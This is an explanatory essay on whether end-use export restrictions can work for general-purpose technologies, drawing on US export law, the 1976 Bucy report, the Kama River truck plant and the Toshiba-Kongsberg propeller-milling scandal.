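# Can End-Use Restrictions Work for General-Purpose Technologies?

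## What is an end-use restriction, and what would it mean for one to work?

An end-use restriction is a rule that allows or forbids a transaction according to what the product will be used for. Governments use these rules mainly in export control law, which requires companies to get a licence before sending certain goods abroad. The rules cover dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Some dual-use goods have only a few known uses, but general-purpose ones such as machine tools, computers, encryption software and AI models have too many to list. End-use restrictions look most attractive for general-purpose products, because the seller could keep nearly all its customers and turn away only the dangerous ones. They are also hardest to apply to these products.

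The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls dual-use exports, describes a titanium-coated pump designed for a missile in its *Definitions of Terms*. Many factories could also use the pump to move corrosive liquids. A government that wants to let a chemical plant have the pump but keep it from a missile programme could write a rule about the pump itself, its buyer or its intended use.

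A rule about the pump is a list-based control, which depends on the product's technical specifications. Officials set limits on properties such as the coating or flow rate, and exporters need a licence for a pump beyond any of those limits, at least for some destinations. The US list of the 1980s had 240 entries over 128 pages, according to *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, a study by the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body. One entry covered pulse modulators with a peak power above 20 megawatts. A customs officer with a data sheet can apply a rule like that. But the chemical plant and the missile programme want the same pump, so the same rule applies to both.

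An end-user restriction applies to who receives or uses a product, whatever they do with it. The best-known US example is the Entity List, BIS's list of organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. According to *EAR Part 744*, a set of BIS training slides by Tongele, Johnson and colleagues, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that an organisation threatens US interests before they list it. Anyone can check whether a name is on the list, but a missile programme can buy under a different name, so BIS tells sellers to be wary of a new customer whose managers overlap with those of a listed company.

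An end-use restriction, strictly speaking, is a rule about purpose. Under such a rule, a seller may supply the pump to anyone who will use it to move industrial chemicals, but not to anyone who will put it in a missile. This is the only kind of rule that matches what the government cares about, but it depends on what the buyer does with the pump after the seller has decided whether to sell it.

In practice governments mix the three. A catch-all control requires a licence for unlisted goods when the seller knows of a forbidden use or user. Tongele and colleagues explain that the American version applies when the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use or user, or when BIS has informed the exporter of it. The US nuclear, missile and chemical weapons catch-alls cover every item subject to the export rules, however ordinary. The categories also overlap, because the US definition of a military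 end user includes any organisation whose activities are meant to support a military end use. A seller may therefore have to find out what a customer does to know whether it is a military end user.

No country can run such rules well alone. From 1949, Western states and Japan coordinated their controls on the Soviet bloc through a committee, CoCom, which they disbanded in March 1994. Members of its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, reached agreement in December 1995, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. According to the WTO, the arrangement now has 42 participating states, which decide by consensus and are bound politically but not legally. Each government therefore decides much for itself. In the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018), the shared catch-all covers only destinations under an arms embargo, and each state defines "military end-use"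 for itself.

### One sale, from the order to the penalty

Suppose a chemical company abroad orders ten of the pumps, which need a licence. The seller first checks whether any of the forbidden uses or users in the rules applies. It then collects an end-use statement, the buyer's written declaration of what the product is for. Wassenaar members have agreed on what this statement should contain. The essential parts are the names of the exporter and the end user, a description of the goods, their quantity or value, their use, a signature and, where appropriate, a promise not to use the goods for anything else. Governments may leave out the parts that would help anyone check the declaration, which are the buyer's consent to an on-site inspection and its promise not to move the goods to another address.

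The seller sends the statement in with its licence application. Officials then judge whether it is plausible. They consider whether a plant of that size needs ten pumps of that quality, whether the people involved are reliable, and whether another government has already refused them. They may consult intelligence services or send someone to visit the buyer. They may also attach conditions, such as proof of delivery or a ban on resale without approval. In calendar year 2025 BIS processed about 30,500 applications in an average of 62 days, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. In fiscal year 2025 it completed 54 visits to buyers before licensing, so almost all decisions rested on documents and whatever the government already knew.

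The seller is also liable under the knowledge standard if it knew, or had reason to know, of a forbidden use. Under the current US definition, knowledge includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability", which a court may infer from conscious disregard of the facts or wilful avoidance of them. In *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), BIS proposed replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not" and adding a "reasonable person" test, but the "high probability" wording was still in force in August 2026.

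BIS's guidance to exporters on knowing their customers shows how the standard applies in practice. A seller has to look out for "red flags", or suspicious circumstances, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, a customer turning down routine installation, or an order for 120-volt equipment in a country that uses 220. If a red flag comes up, the seller must inquire, and if it cannot explain the oddity, it should drop the sale or take the matter to BIS. It may not tell its sales staff to avoid the subject of end use, which BIS calls self-blinding and usually treats as an aggravating factor. But if nothing looks odd, the seller has no general duty to "go behind" what the customer has told it. A seller deceived by a convincing lie therefore has no reason to investigate and is generally not liable.

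Post-shipment verification is an official visit to the buyer after delivery to check that the product is there and is being used as stated. BIS completed 1,786 of these visits in fiscal year 2025. If it cannot complete one because nobody can find the buyer or the host government will not cooperate, it can put the buyer on its Unverified List. Exporters then cannot use licence exceptions for that buyer, and a long refusal to cooperate may put the buyer on the Entity List. In a footnote, Wassenaar members describe such checks as voluntary and unenforceable. They say that regular visits cannot guarantee permanent compliance and that the only benefit is information for future licensing decisions.

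The last step is the penalty. BIS reported 65 criminal convictions in fiscal year 2025 and about $108 million in civil penalties. Of the three cases it presents as landmarks, two are settlements with companies that exported to parties on the Entity List, and the third is an indictment over servers that the defendants allegedly routed to China through Southeast Asia. All three concern who received the goods or where they went, not a buyer who took lawful delivery and then put the product to a forbidden use. Three cases prove little, but this pattern is to be expected because a prosecutor can document a name or a destination far more easily than a purpose.

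### Why general-purpose goods are the hard case

Officials can mostly tell from its specifications that a missile guidance unit is for military use, because few civilians want one. Specifications are less informative for a pump, and tell officials almost nothing about the use of a lathe or a computer, because a machine that works well in a car factory also works well in an arms factory. Changing the performance threshold at which controls apply does not separate the uses. A low threshold catches hospitals and universities, and a high one misses any weapons maker who can manage with modest equipment.

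Wassenaar members' criteria for listing an item include "the ability to make a clear and objective specification". For the Sensitive List, a stricter tier of dual-use goods, members should leave out general commercial materials and components, according to a note to that list's criteria. This approach is sensible, but it means that the most general goods tend to fall outside the lists, so only rules about users and uses can cover them.

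The second difficulty is that a buyer declares a use once but can change it at any time. The chemical company may be honest when it signs, then lose a contract, change owners or be approached by its defence ministry, and the pumps may end up in a missile. Wallerstein and Snyder (1991), in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, mention that during the Cold War the Soviet army in Afghanistan used trucks from the Kama River plant, which Western companies had built. For military equipment, Wassenaar members hold that an end-use promise should stay valid for as long as the equipment is usable, which can be decades.

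Some products are easier to put to a different use than others. To change a pump's use, someone has to unbolt it and carry it to another building, while a computer's owner only has to run a different program.

### Four tests

The same four questions apply to every case that follows, from machine tools to AI models.

1. **Could anyone tell a false declaration from a true one?** The evidence has to exist at the time of sale. A bakery that wants lasers gives itself away. A real chemical company that also works for a missile programme does not, because it has an address, a trading record and a believable need for pumps. The more general the product, the more buyers have a believable need for it, and the less a plausibility check can tell officials. Forgery makes matters worse, and Wassenaar members acknowledge that it occurs.

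2. **Could anyone see the use afterwards?** An inspector who finds ten pumps at the declared address has learned where the pumps are. To learn what they are for, the inspector needs the use to leave some trace, and needs to be let in to look for it.

3. **Could the supplier stop the use once it was found?** A government can refuse the next licence, but the pumps already delivered go on pumping. What leverage remains comes from spare parts, repairs and upgrades. BIS counts it as a red flag when someone asks a supplier to service an item that a third party has altered for a more advanced use, so a supplier in that position has something to withhold. A buyer who never wanted the maintenance contract has less to lose.

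4. **Could the buyer get the same thing elsewhere?** The term for this is foreign availability, the extent to which a buyer can get a comparable product elsewhere without restriction. Wallerstein and Snyder trace its entry into US licensing law to 1969, and it is now one of the Wassenaar criteria for listing an item. It matters in a particular way for limits by purpose. If a rival sells the same pump with no questions, the missile programme will go there, and so may honest customers who dislike paperwork and inspections.

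### Four meanings of "work"

People who argue about whether export controls work often mean different things by "work". The most demanding meaning is prevention, where the forbidden use does not happen. To achieve this, a restriction by purpose needs a way either to spot a false declaration before the sale or to detect the use and stop it soon after. Most defenders of export controls promise less than prevention. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a study for the US Congress, conceded that controls cannot completely block the spread of weapons, but said they can make a weapons programme more difficult and expensive, and so buy time for other policies. It also warned that these benefits are hard to measure and depend above all on whether other supplier countries cooperate.

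"Working" could thus also mean delaying a buyer or raising its costs, and both are reasonable goals. But the Office of Technology Assessment was weighing export controls as a whole, including flat refusals, which delay a buyer by making it look for another source. An end-use restriction allows the sale, so once the pumps have arrived, the remaining delay may be no more than the time it takes to move them. The restriction does force a dishonest buyer to maintain a cover story. That requires a front company with a believable business, false papers and a middleman's fee, and the buyer risks losing later deliveries if the story fails. This may be a small burden for a state weapons programme, but it could be enough to matter to a small group without money or contacts.

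In the last sense, a restriction works if it makes violations punishable. This requires the least from inspectors, because evidence can turn up years later and by accident. US rules forbid misrepresentation in export documents, so a false end-use statement is an offence even if nobody could have recognised it as false at the time. Prosecutors can usually reach the seller but often can't reach the foreign buyer, and the main sanction against the buyer is a place on the Entity List. Convicting an exporter five years after the pumps reached the missile factory punishes the violation, but it prevents nothing unless it deters other exporters.

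## Why did a Pentagon panel reject promises about use in 1976?

In the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ease their rivalry, a policy known as détente, and American companies wanted to sell more to the Soviet bloc. Many of the goods were dual-use, and US officials increasingly relied on buyers' promises about how they would use them. The Pentagon's research director asked a task force from industry and government to examine how the country controlled such exports. The task force presented its findings in the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy report after the task force's chairman, J. Fred Bucy of the electronics company Texas Instruments.

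In his covering memorandum, Bucy wrote that end-use statements and safeguards "should not be relied upon nor used". Finding V, the part of the report on which that sentence is based, is worded more carefully and makes some exceptions.

### The argument against promises

The panel used "deterrents" to mean the legal conditions that officials attached to exports they would otherwise have restricted. One was the end-use statement. Another was the safeguard, such as visits to the buyer's site or a rule that only US-based staff could maintain the equipment. Officials had borrowed safeguards from the nuclear trade and, by 1976, had applied them only to computers and inertial navigation equipment. They assumed that these conditions would discourage misuse enough to make the sales safe.

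The panel's objection starts from the problem of the titanium-coated pump, which is that neither the specifications nor the performance of a multi-purpose product confines it to civilian use. A signed statement does not change the product, so the panel concluded that end-use statements could not prevent the military use of manufacturing equipment inherently capable of making strategic products.

The panel wanted officials to judge a product by its intrinsic utility, meaning what it enables its owner to do, whatever use the buyer declares. They would ask whether the product had significant military utility in itself and whether it supplied a critical manufacturing capability. If the answer to such questions was no, they could approve the sale quickly without worrying much about the buyer's stated use, but if it was yes, the buyer's assurances should not change their minds. The panel also expected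 this to save time, because the export office was judging more than 200 licence requests a day case by case, while a test of capability could cover whole classes of products and even let a computer do the first sorting.

The panel worried most about the transfer of know-how. It ranked 17 ways of transferring technology, with turnkey factories, which a supplier builds and hands over ready to run, at the top. Sales of products without maintenance and operating data came near the bottom. A supplier can stop sending parts if a buyer breaks a promise about a machine, but it has nothing to withhold if the promise was about a manufacturing method, because the buyer has already learned it. The panel also pointed out that programmers and technicians trained on a large commercial computer can later move to military work, even if the buyer keeps its promises about the computer.

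Safeguards also depended on the seller, who had to report its own customer's violations. The panel thought this conflict of interest made rigorous enforcement unlikely. A company that reported its customer could expose its staff, who had no diplomatic protection, to a hostile government. It had another reason to keep quiet because the US government temporarily refused licences to the exporter after more severe violations.

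Three years later the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked how this reporting worked for computers. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1979), officials had 107 open agreements on file, probably not all of them, and no system for telling whether the sellers' reports had arrived. The licensing officer who read the reports had found nothing wrong in them, but did not know whether companies were sending them all. The auditors asked to see the reports for three sales. For one sale, officials had received none. When they contacted the company, it sent a report and asked whether reports were due quarterly or yearly, although the licence required them monthly. Another company had sent three quarterly reports late in one batch and still owed two. Another CoCom country was responsible for the third sale. These findings do not show that sellers were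 hiding violations, but the government would probably not have noticed if they had been.

### What the panel allowed

The panel accepted that end-use statements are useful for products with "direct consumption applications that cannot be altered". It gave no example, but a vaccine would probably qualify, because patients use it up and it is hard to turn into anything else. The panel also allowed that conditions attached to product sales "may have some face value" if the government could enforce them. Even for computers, where it was most sceptical, it said that safeguards might deter military use, although nobody could be sure of detecting it.

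The panel wanted a drastically shorter CoCom list and quick approval for most commercial products, and it accepted that some undesirable technology would get through. Companies like those of its industry members stood to gain from this. But the panel also wanted tight control over joint ventures, turnkey factories and licences that included teaching, which such companies also sold.

Intrinsic utility proved hard to apply. GAO cites an export control official who said that almost every item on CoCom's list could qualify under one of the panel's questions. By mid-1977 Pentagon staff following the report's approach had drawn up three overlapping lists, with 106, 178 and 140 items. In 1987 a National Academies panel judged the Bucy criteria sound in theory but not always useful in practice. Its members tried to devise an alternative and gave up, according to *Findings and Key Judgments of the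 Panel*.

The difficulty is greatest for general-purpose goods. A lathe's capabilities are no better a guide than the buyer's stated intentions to whether it will be put to civilian or military use. Officials who follow the Bucy panel's approach therefore have to choose between selling the lathe to everyone in a country and selling it to no one there.

### What if the buyer keeps its promise?

The fungibility objection is that a promise about use may fail to protect the seller's country even when the buyer keeps it. Resources are fungible when their owner can move them from one purpose to another, as a government can usually do with money and often with labour. A buyer that uses a purchase only for civilian purposes may therefore save resources and spend them on its army.

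The National Academies panel showed how far this reasoning can go by imagining three officials. One would restrict only goods going directly into military systems. Another would add computer-controlled production lines, however harmless their output, because manufacturing capacity matters in war. A third would restrict subsidised grain, because the Soviet Union could use the resources it saved for military purposes. The subsidy makes the point clearer, since the seller's government is paying part of the buyer's food bill, but the same reasoning applies to unsubsidised goods. A country generally imports something because making it at home or going without would cost more, so almost any import frees some resources, whether it is shoes or pumps. The reasoning therefore supports a general embargo and doesn't help officials decide which uses to allow.

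Such trade may not even help the buyer's army. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983) records an American dispute over grain sales to the Soviet Union. Some critics argued that imported grain let Soviet leaders avoid farm reform and concentrate on industry and the military. The Reagan administration argued that grain purchases used up foreign currency that might otherwise have gone to technology. Both effects are plausible, and their relative size depends on the price of the grain and on what the Soviet government would have done without it.

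The National Academies panel also noted that some observers expected Soviet civilian growth to reduce the threat to the West in the long run. The panel proposed that CoCom countries control only technologies that are easy to identify with military uses, because the countries had to agree on what they were controlling.

Fungibility is a more serious concern when a civilian product can directly replace something an army needs. Grain sales help an army only indirectly, but a new truck on a collective farm may free an older one for the army the same week. The most disputed American sale of the 1970s was for a truck factory.

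### The Kama River truck plant

In 1976, the Soviet Union began making trucks at the Kama River plant, the largest truck factory in the world. It had bought nearly $1.3 billion worth of Western equipment, technology and engineering help for the project, about $500 million of it from American companies. The CIA's *Truck Production at the Soviet Kama River Plant* (1985) estimated that these purchases had probably brought the plant into operation at least five years sooner.

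In late 1979 Lawrence Brady, a senior official in the Commerce Department's export office, told a congressional committee that the Soviet Union was violating US export controls by diverting Kama trucks to military use. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the Secretary of Commerce disagreed, holding that nobody had violated the licences, because they did not restrict end use. The only restrictions on the plant's computer concerned its capabilities. A few days after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Farnsworth (1980) reported in the New York Times, in *Soviet Is Using Trucks U.S. Technology Built in Afghan Operations*, that the agreement on American help had not restricted the use of the trucks. The American licences had not required a promise about end use, although people often remember Kama River as a broken promise.

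CIA analysts estimated that between 45,000 and 65,000 Kama trucks, or roughly one in ten of those built, went to the Soviet armed forces by the end of 1984. The share was at least 5 percent up to 1981 and rose steeply from 1982, as the plant increased production of a more rugged model designed mainly for the military. The analysts expected it to reach 20 to 30 percent, about the same as the military's share of all Soviet trucks. In the Soviet transport units they examined in East Germany, Kama models made up about 65 percent of the trucks in use in 1983.

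*Lawsuit to Discover Technology Shipments*, a column on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, claims that the plant was also producing armoured personnel carriers, citing a CIA official's testimony to Congress. But CIA analysts wrote in their 1985 assessment that they believed the plant made no military vehicles except trucks, and no engines for tanks or personnel carriers.

An end-use clause would have been fairly easy to check. Trucks are large and stand outdoors, and the CIA analysts could estimate how many in the plant's rail yard were painted olive drab. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the US government had known since 1977 that some Kama trucks were going to military users, but it had little power to stop them. After the invasion, the United States blocked an engine assembly line that the American company Ingersoll-Rand was due to supply, and by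 1981 it had halted all shipments of equipment and spare parts to the plant. The Reagan administration told Congress that blocking the line had greatly delayed the expansion of engine production, but Ingersoll-Rand officials testified that the Soviets had ordered a replacement from a division of the Italian company Fiat. The CIA analysts found short-term disruption and some lost production, but said that the plant had generally got what it needed from Western Europe, Japan or Soviet industry. The American computer in the plant's foundry kept running on parts from Western Europe.

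The plant's history supports part of what the panel said about know-how. The analysts thought Soviet engineers had probably already applied their experience there to other vehicles. But the transfer went less smoothly than the panel's ranking of turnkey factories might suggest. Within two years, abuse, vandalism and theft had left most of the plant's 86 imported riveting machines out of order.

A promise would also have had to last for decades. Nearly half of KamAZ's reported 2025 sales did not appear in civilian registrations, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's KamAZ Sees Nearly Half of Output Shift to Defense Orders* (2026). This is an indirect measure of military sales, and exports may account for some of the gap, but one dealer said that half of current production was going out on military plates.

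### The Bryant grinders

The Bryant Chucking Grinder Company of Vermont made the Centalign-B, a machine that ground parts for miniature ball bearings to very fine tolerances. Such bearings are used in civilian instruments and in missile guidance systems. According to the critics' version, given in another Schlafly column, *Exporting U.S. Technology*, the United States licensed the machines for export to the Soviet Union in 1972, the Soviets imported 164 of them, and the machines were critical to the guidance of long-range missiles, including those with several warheads.

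Officials justified the sale by arguing that the Soviet Union could buy comparable grinders elsewhere. GAO, which later reviewed the grinder licences, reported that the Commerce Department sent a technician to a Swiss bearing manufacturer that had reportedly sold bearings and grinders to the Soviet Union. He watched American and Swiss machines working side by side and concluded "without reservation" that they were comparable. GAO objected that this reasoning contradicted President Nixon's trade policy, which ruled out considering foreign availability when an export would contribute significantly to Soviet military hardware. The comparison also did not show whether Swiss companies could have supplied as many machines.

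It is harder to establish how much the grinders helped Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union first deployed a missile with several independently aimed warheads in 1974, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), a study of the Soviet missile build-up. Its engineers must have designed and tested that missile before machines licensed in 1972 could have made much difference, which counts against the idea that the American grinders gave the Soviets multiple warheads. The machines may still have helped them make more or better guidance units as they added about 500 warheads a year to their land-based force in the mid-1970s.

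A promise of civilian use would have been much harder to check for the grinders than for the Kama River truck factory. A finished bearing is hidden inside a gyroscope, and an inspector who found the grinders running at a civilian factory would still not know where the bearings went. The panel's own test works better on the grinders, because a machine that makes guidance-quality bearings has obvious military uses whoever buys it, while a truck factory is useful to any economy and any army.

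### No assurance, or no effect?

Neither sale shows how well promises work, since the Kama River licences had no end-use clause and the dispute over the grinders was about Swiss competition. The Bucy panel reasoned from what a signature can do and gave no figures for how many buyers had kept or broken their word. Its reasoning supports the claim that end-use conditions give no "positive assurance" against diversion, but does not show that they have no effect. A buyer who could break a promise may still decide not to risk later deliveries.

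There is some evidence that the export control system as a whole hindered the Soviets. The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* (1987) concluded that controls made Soviet acquisition harder and more expensive but rarely stopped it completely. Intelligence sources estimated that the Soviets paid at least twice the market price for illegally obtained dual-use technology, and documents from French intelligence indicated that the Soviets met only about a third of their requirements each year. But these figures mostly reflect refusals and policing, and a buyer who gets a licence by signing a false statement may avoid much of that difficulty and expense.

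In its last recommendation on the subject, the Defense Science Board panel said officials should not rely on promises when they need "a high degree of certainty" that the buyer will not divert the product. By that standard, a promise might be acceptable for trucks, since a few thousand in the wrong hands would do limited harm, but not for machines that make parts for nuclear missiles.

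## What did the Toshiba-Kongsberg case show about machine tools?

The Bucy panel worried that a buyer might break its promise after an honest sale, but in the best-known export scandal of the 1980s, the sellers lied as well. In 1983 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, delivered four giant machines for cutting ship propellers to a shipyard in Leningrad. Their computer controls came from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer. Both companies had told their governments that the equipment was simpler than it was and was going to a civilian site. American officials believed that the shipyard used it to make Soviet submarines quieter.

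### The sale

In autumn 1979 the Soviet trade organisation Tekmashimport asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with a Moscow office, to find a supplier of computer-controlled milling machines. Wako Koeki approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba. *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a Norwegian study of the affair, describes how the parties agreed on four MBP-110 machines for about $17 million. Each machine was two storeys high and could cut propellers up to 11 metres across.

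A milling machine cuts metal with a rotating tool. Its axes are the directions in which it can slide or turn the tool or the workpiece, and cutting complicated shapes requires moving several of them at the same time. Two are enough to cut a curved outline in a flat plate. A propeller blade curves and twists along its whole length, and the MBP-110 could move nine axes at once to follow the blade's shape.

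The Soviet negotiators also insisted that Kongsberg supply the numerical controllers, the computers that guide the machines' movements. Wicken does not know why they chose Kongsberg, but the company had recently supplied a large order to a Soviet factory at Volgodonsk. The negotiators told both companies that they wanted equipment better than the CoCom rules allowed. The rules then permitted only controllers that moved at most two axes at once and that users could not reprogram like a computer. Kongsberg made a model for Eastern Europe, the NC2000, that was supposed to stay within these limits, but it agreed to deliver, under the same name, a version that controlled nine axes. It signed its contract, worth about $2 million, on 24 April 1981.

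In *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, a law review article, Wrubel (1989) counts five contracts. Under one, C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, sold the four machines to Tekmashimport with five years of service and spare parts. C. Itoh had taken over from Wako Koeki, a smaller company whose trade with Vietnam had already drawn the attention of export officials. Kongsberg had one contract with Tekmashimport, which included service, and another with Toshiba Machine, which was to fit the controllers before shipping. The other two contracts gave Wako Koeki its finder's fee.

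In May 1981 Toshiba Machine asked Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) for permission to export a two-axis machine, the TDP 70/110, saying it would help improve the electricity supply in Leningrad. MITI granted the licence. Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that its controllers were for a less sophisticated machine, also at a civilian site in Leningrad. The machines went to the Baltic shipyard instead. Engineers from Japan and Norway travelled to the Soviet Union six times over 18 months to install them, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to inspect what they had bought.

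According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Toshiba Machine agreed in April 1983 to sell four more propeller-milling machines, with five axes, for $10.7 million. It used the same trick, disguising them as drilling machines, and all four were running in Leningrad by late 1984.

### Discovery and penalties

No licensing office or customs service uncovered the sale. According to Wicken, Wako Koeki dismissed its Moscow representative, Kumagai, who allegedly threatened to reveal everything unless Toshiba paid him. When nobody paid, he wrote to CoCom in December 1985. Pentagon officials instead told Wrubel's sources that they had deduced the sale from a series of clues. King's College London says one clue was the discovery that Soviet submarines had become quieter. Both versions may be true. Either way, the first machines had by then been in the shipyard for about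 two years.

Japanese police raided 14 Toshiba Machine offices and homes on 30 April 1987, according to a chronology in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987). Two weeks later the government barred Toshiba Machine from all trade with 14 Soviet bloc countries for a year. It also stopped C. Itoh from exporting machine tools to those countries for three months and sent Wako Koeki a warning letter. Police arrested two managers, and the chairman and president of the parent company resigned. King's College London puts the value of the trade ban at more than $100 million. The court fined Toshiba only $15,000, according to *The Return of Export Controls* (Bown 2023).

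Norway's legal options were even more limited, because breaking the CoCom rules was not a crime there. Prosecutors could charge Kongsberg's sales manager, Bernhard John Green, only with giving false information to the trade ministry. A two-year time limit on export control offences ran out on 4 June 1987, just as the investigators finished their first round of work. The government closed Kongsberg's trading company, including its Moscow office, and ended all support for equipment already delivered.

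On 1 July 1987 nine members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers outside the Capitol in protest, and many of their colleagues wanted to ban imports from both companies. The Reagan administration opposed the bills. In a White House statement of 18 September (Reagan Library, 1987), it argued that the real problem was weak national control systems, which the allied governments had to fix. Congress included milder sanctions in its 1988 trade law, partly because the US military needed the companies' products, including Kongsberg's Penguin missile.

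### A lie about the machine

The declared use of the machines that Toshiba Machine sold to the Soviet buyer was false, but the lie about the machines themselves mattered more, because CoCom used a list-based control that depended on the number of axes. If Toshiba Machine had admitted that its machines had nine axes, MITI could not have approved the export on its own, even for a civilian purpose. Japan would have had to ask CoCom for an exception, which every member had to approve, and the United States would almost certainly have refused.

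The false specification was essential to the deception, while the false address mainly made the application look routine. If the company had lied about the number of axes but disclosed that the machines were going to the shipyard, officials might have asked more questions. But a two-axis machine was a permitted product, and Kongsberg had already sold controllers to the same yard in the mid-1970s. A power utility could plausibly want a simple machine tool, so nobody had a reason to look further.

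The Toshiba-Kongsberg case provides little evidence about whether end-use restrictions work when the seller is honest. It does show the risk of relying on unchecked declarations of any kind, including those about technical specifications, which are meant to be the reliable part of export control. The Bucy panel's preference for judging a product by its intrinsic utility would not have helped either, because an official judging what a machine can do still has to find out which machine is being shipped.

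### Who could have checked?

A MITI official could have caught the lie by asking for Toshiba's sales brochures and comparing prices. The brochures did not list a TDP 70/110, according to press reports that Wrubel cites, while the company's catalogue did include the MBP-110, at $4 million to $5 million each. None of MITI's inspectors questioned the application. Japanese newspapers later reported that a MITI official had explained to Toshiba Machine how to get around the rules, which, if true, would be worse than carelessness.

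Even without collusion, the system was not designed to detect false applications. Nomos Corporation's *Japan's Strategic Trade Controls*, a study of the reforms that followed, reports that officials largely trusted companies to file truthfully. The ministry also had a weak legal basis for enforcing CoCom's security rules, because a Tokyo court had ruled in 1969 that it could restrict exports only for economic reasons. It continued to apply the rules anyway, and exporters rarely objected.

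The Norwegian ministry knew even less about what it was approving. In August 1977 Kongsberg had given it a list headed "NATO Embargo", with a note that the embargo did not cover the NC2000. The company's later applications for that model referred to the list but did not say how many axes the controller could move at once. The legality of each sale depended on that number. To check it, the ministry would first have had to add a question to its form. Wrubel reports that Norway had six officials overseeing export licences, compared with 488 in the US Commerce Department's licensing office alone.

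The next chance to check the goods was at the port. Wicken writes that customs services in Norway, Japan and the United States were not equipped to inspect them, so control depended on the companies' own diligence and a check of the documents. A better check would have required an engineer. A controller's capability also depended partly on its software. Witnesses said the controllers on one Kongsberg order could handle four axes only because staff had reused an old program, and that the machines they ran could move only three. An inspector judging by the hardware could have overestimated or underestimated what the equipment could do.

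After delivery, the engineers who installed the machines in a shipyard were best placed to notice the violation. Wicken thinks the technicians who did the practical work in Leningrad must have known the sale was illegal. But they worked for the sellers, and the Bucy panel had already warned that sellers could not be relied on to report their own customers.

Japan's reforms show how much its export controls had lacked. MITI raised its staff for strategic exports from 40 to 103 within about a year. A new law gave it clear authority to restrict exports for security reasons, lengthened the maximum prison term from three years to five, and made attempted violations punishable for the first time. Officials also pressed companies to set up internal control programmes, and about 2,200 did. These measures made lying riskier and more likely to be caught when the paperwork was reviewed. Even so, Nomos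 Corporation describes a system in which Japanese authority over goods ended, strictly speaking, when they left the country.

### The other sales

Investigators soon found that the Toshiba order was one of many. Norwegian police examined 141 controllers that Kongsberg had sold to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987 and concluded that the sale of 112 of them had breached the CoCom rules.

The total of 141 controllers makes the trade look worse than it was. Thirty-two were early computerised models that Kongsberg sold before CoCom had made clear whether its rules covered them, and the police did not blame the company for those sales. Most of the others handled three axes. Western governments commonly licensed three-axis controllers, but Kongsberg had never applied for licences, and some employees told the police they thought they had a general permission. Wicken judges that 17 of the 141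 gave the Soviet Union something it could not have bought legally. Three of these went to Volgodonsk from 1978, along with a repair shop that may have let Soviet engineers upgrade simpler controllers. The other 14 could move five or nine axes; four were for Toshiba's machines and ten for machines from the French company Forrest Line.

French sales of this kind dated back to the mid-1970s, when Forrest Line's predecessor used Kongsberg controllers in five-axis machines for Soviet shipyards. It emerged at a 1976 CoCom meeting that France had not submitted the sales for approval because it disagreed with the American and British view that the embargo covered the complete package. Norway did not ask for the certificate in which an importing government promises to control any re-export, even after the meeting established that it should. A Norwegian controller could therefore reach Leningrad through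 France without either government taking responsibility for it.

Bown adds that Kongsberg had worked since the early 1970s with toolmakers in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain to sell potentially dangerous equipment to the Soviet Union. The governments of those countries then investigated and found further offences. American companies were also at fault. After the United States tightened enforcement in 1982, its officials uncovered 2,851 attempted illegal sales of high technology, worth $177 million, in a little over two years.

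Honest companies lost business to less scrupulous ones. In 1976 the American manufacturer Cyril Bath applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. According to Wrubel, Washington first refused, then changed its mind because French companies already supplied such presses. But France had never asked CoCom's permission and did not admit to the sales, so CoCom rejected the American request.

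Kongsberg's motives were mostly commercial. Its computer division had hardly ever made a profit and was close to shutting down when it took the Toshiba and Forrest Line orders. Green said that the company would not have won the Toshiba contract if it had followed the rules. Wicken found that many Norwegian engineers saw the CoCom lists as a way to protect American manufacturers. Green also said that the system he had sold was more or less obsolete and could have had little military value.

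### How much quieter did the submarines become?

During the Cold War, each side tracked the other's submarines mainly by their noise, which comes from the machinery inside the hull, the water flowing past it, and the propeller. According to Wrubel, a spy ring led by the American naval officer John Walker told the Soviets that the US Navy was following their submarines by propeller noise, and the Soviets then looked for machines that could cut better propellers.

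Some American politicians said that the new machines had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to one-twentieth. Senator Jesse Helms claimed that NATO specialists, who could once hear a Soviet submarine from 200 miles away, now had to be within 10 miles. According to one story in Washington, American submarines had followed a noisy Soviet boat into port, and it had come out much quieter.

But Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since the second half of the 1960s. Researchers at Norway's defence research establishment said that many small changes had halved the noise about every three years. At that rate, noise would fall twentyfold in about 13 years without any single breakthrough. The Soviet navy also introduced several new classes of submarine in the early 1980s, with better hulls, power plants and coatings as well as better propellers. Melvyn Paisley, an assistant secretary of the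 US Navy, said that the Soviets had not, for the most part, stolen or bought their advances from the United States. He made an exception for acoustics and production technology, a category that includes the propeller machines.

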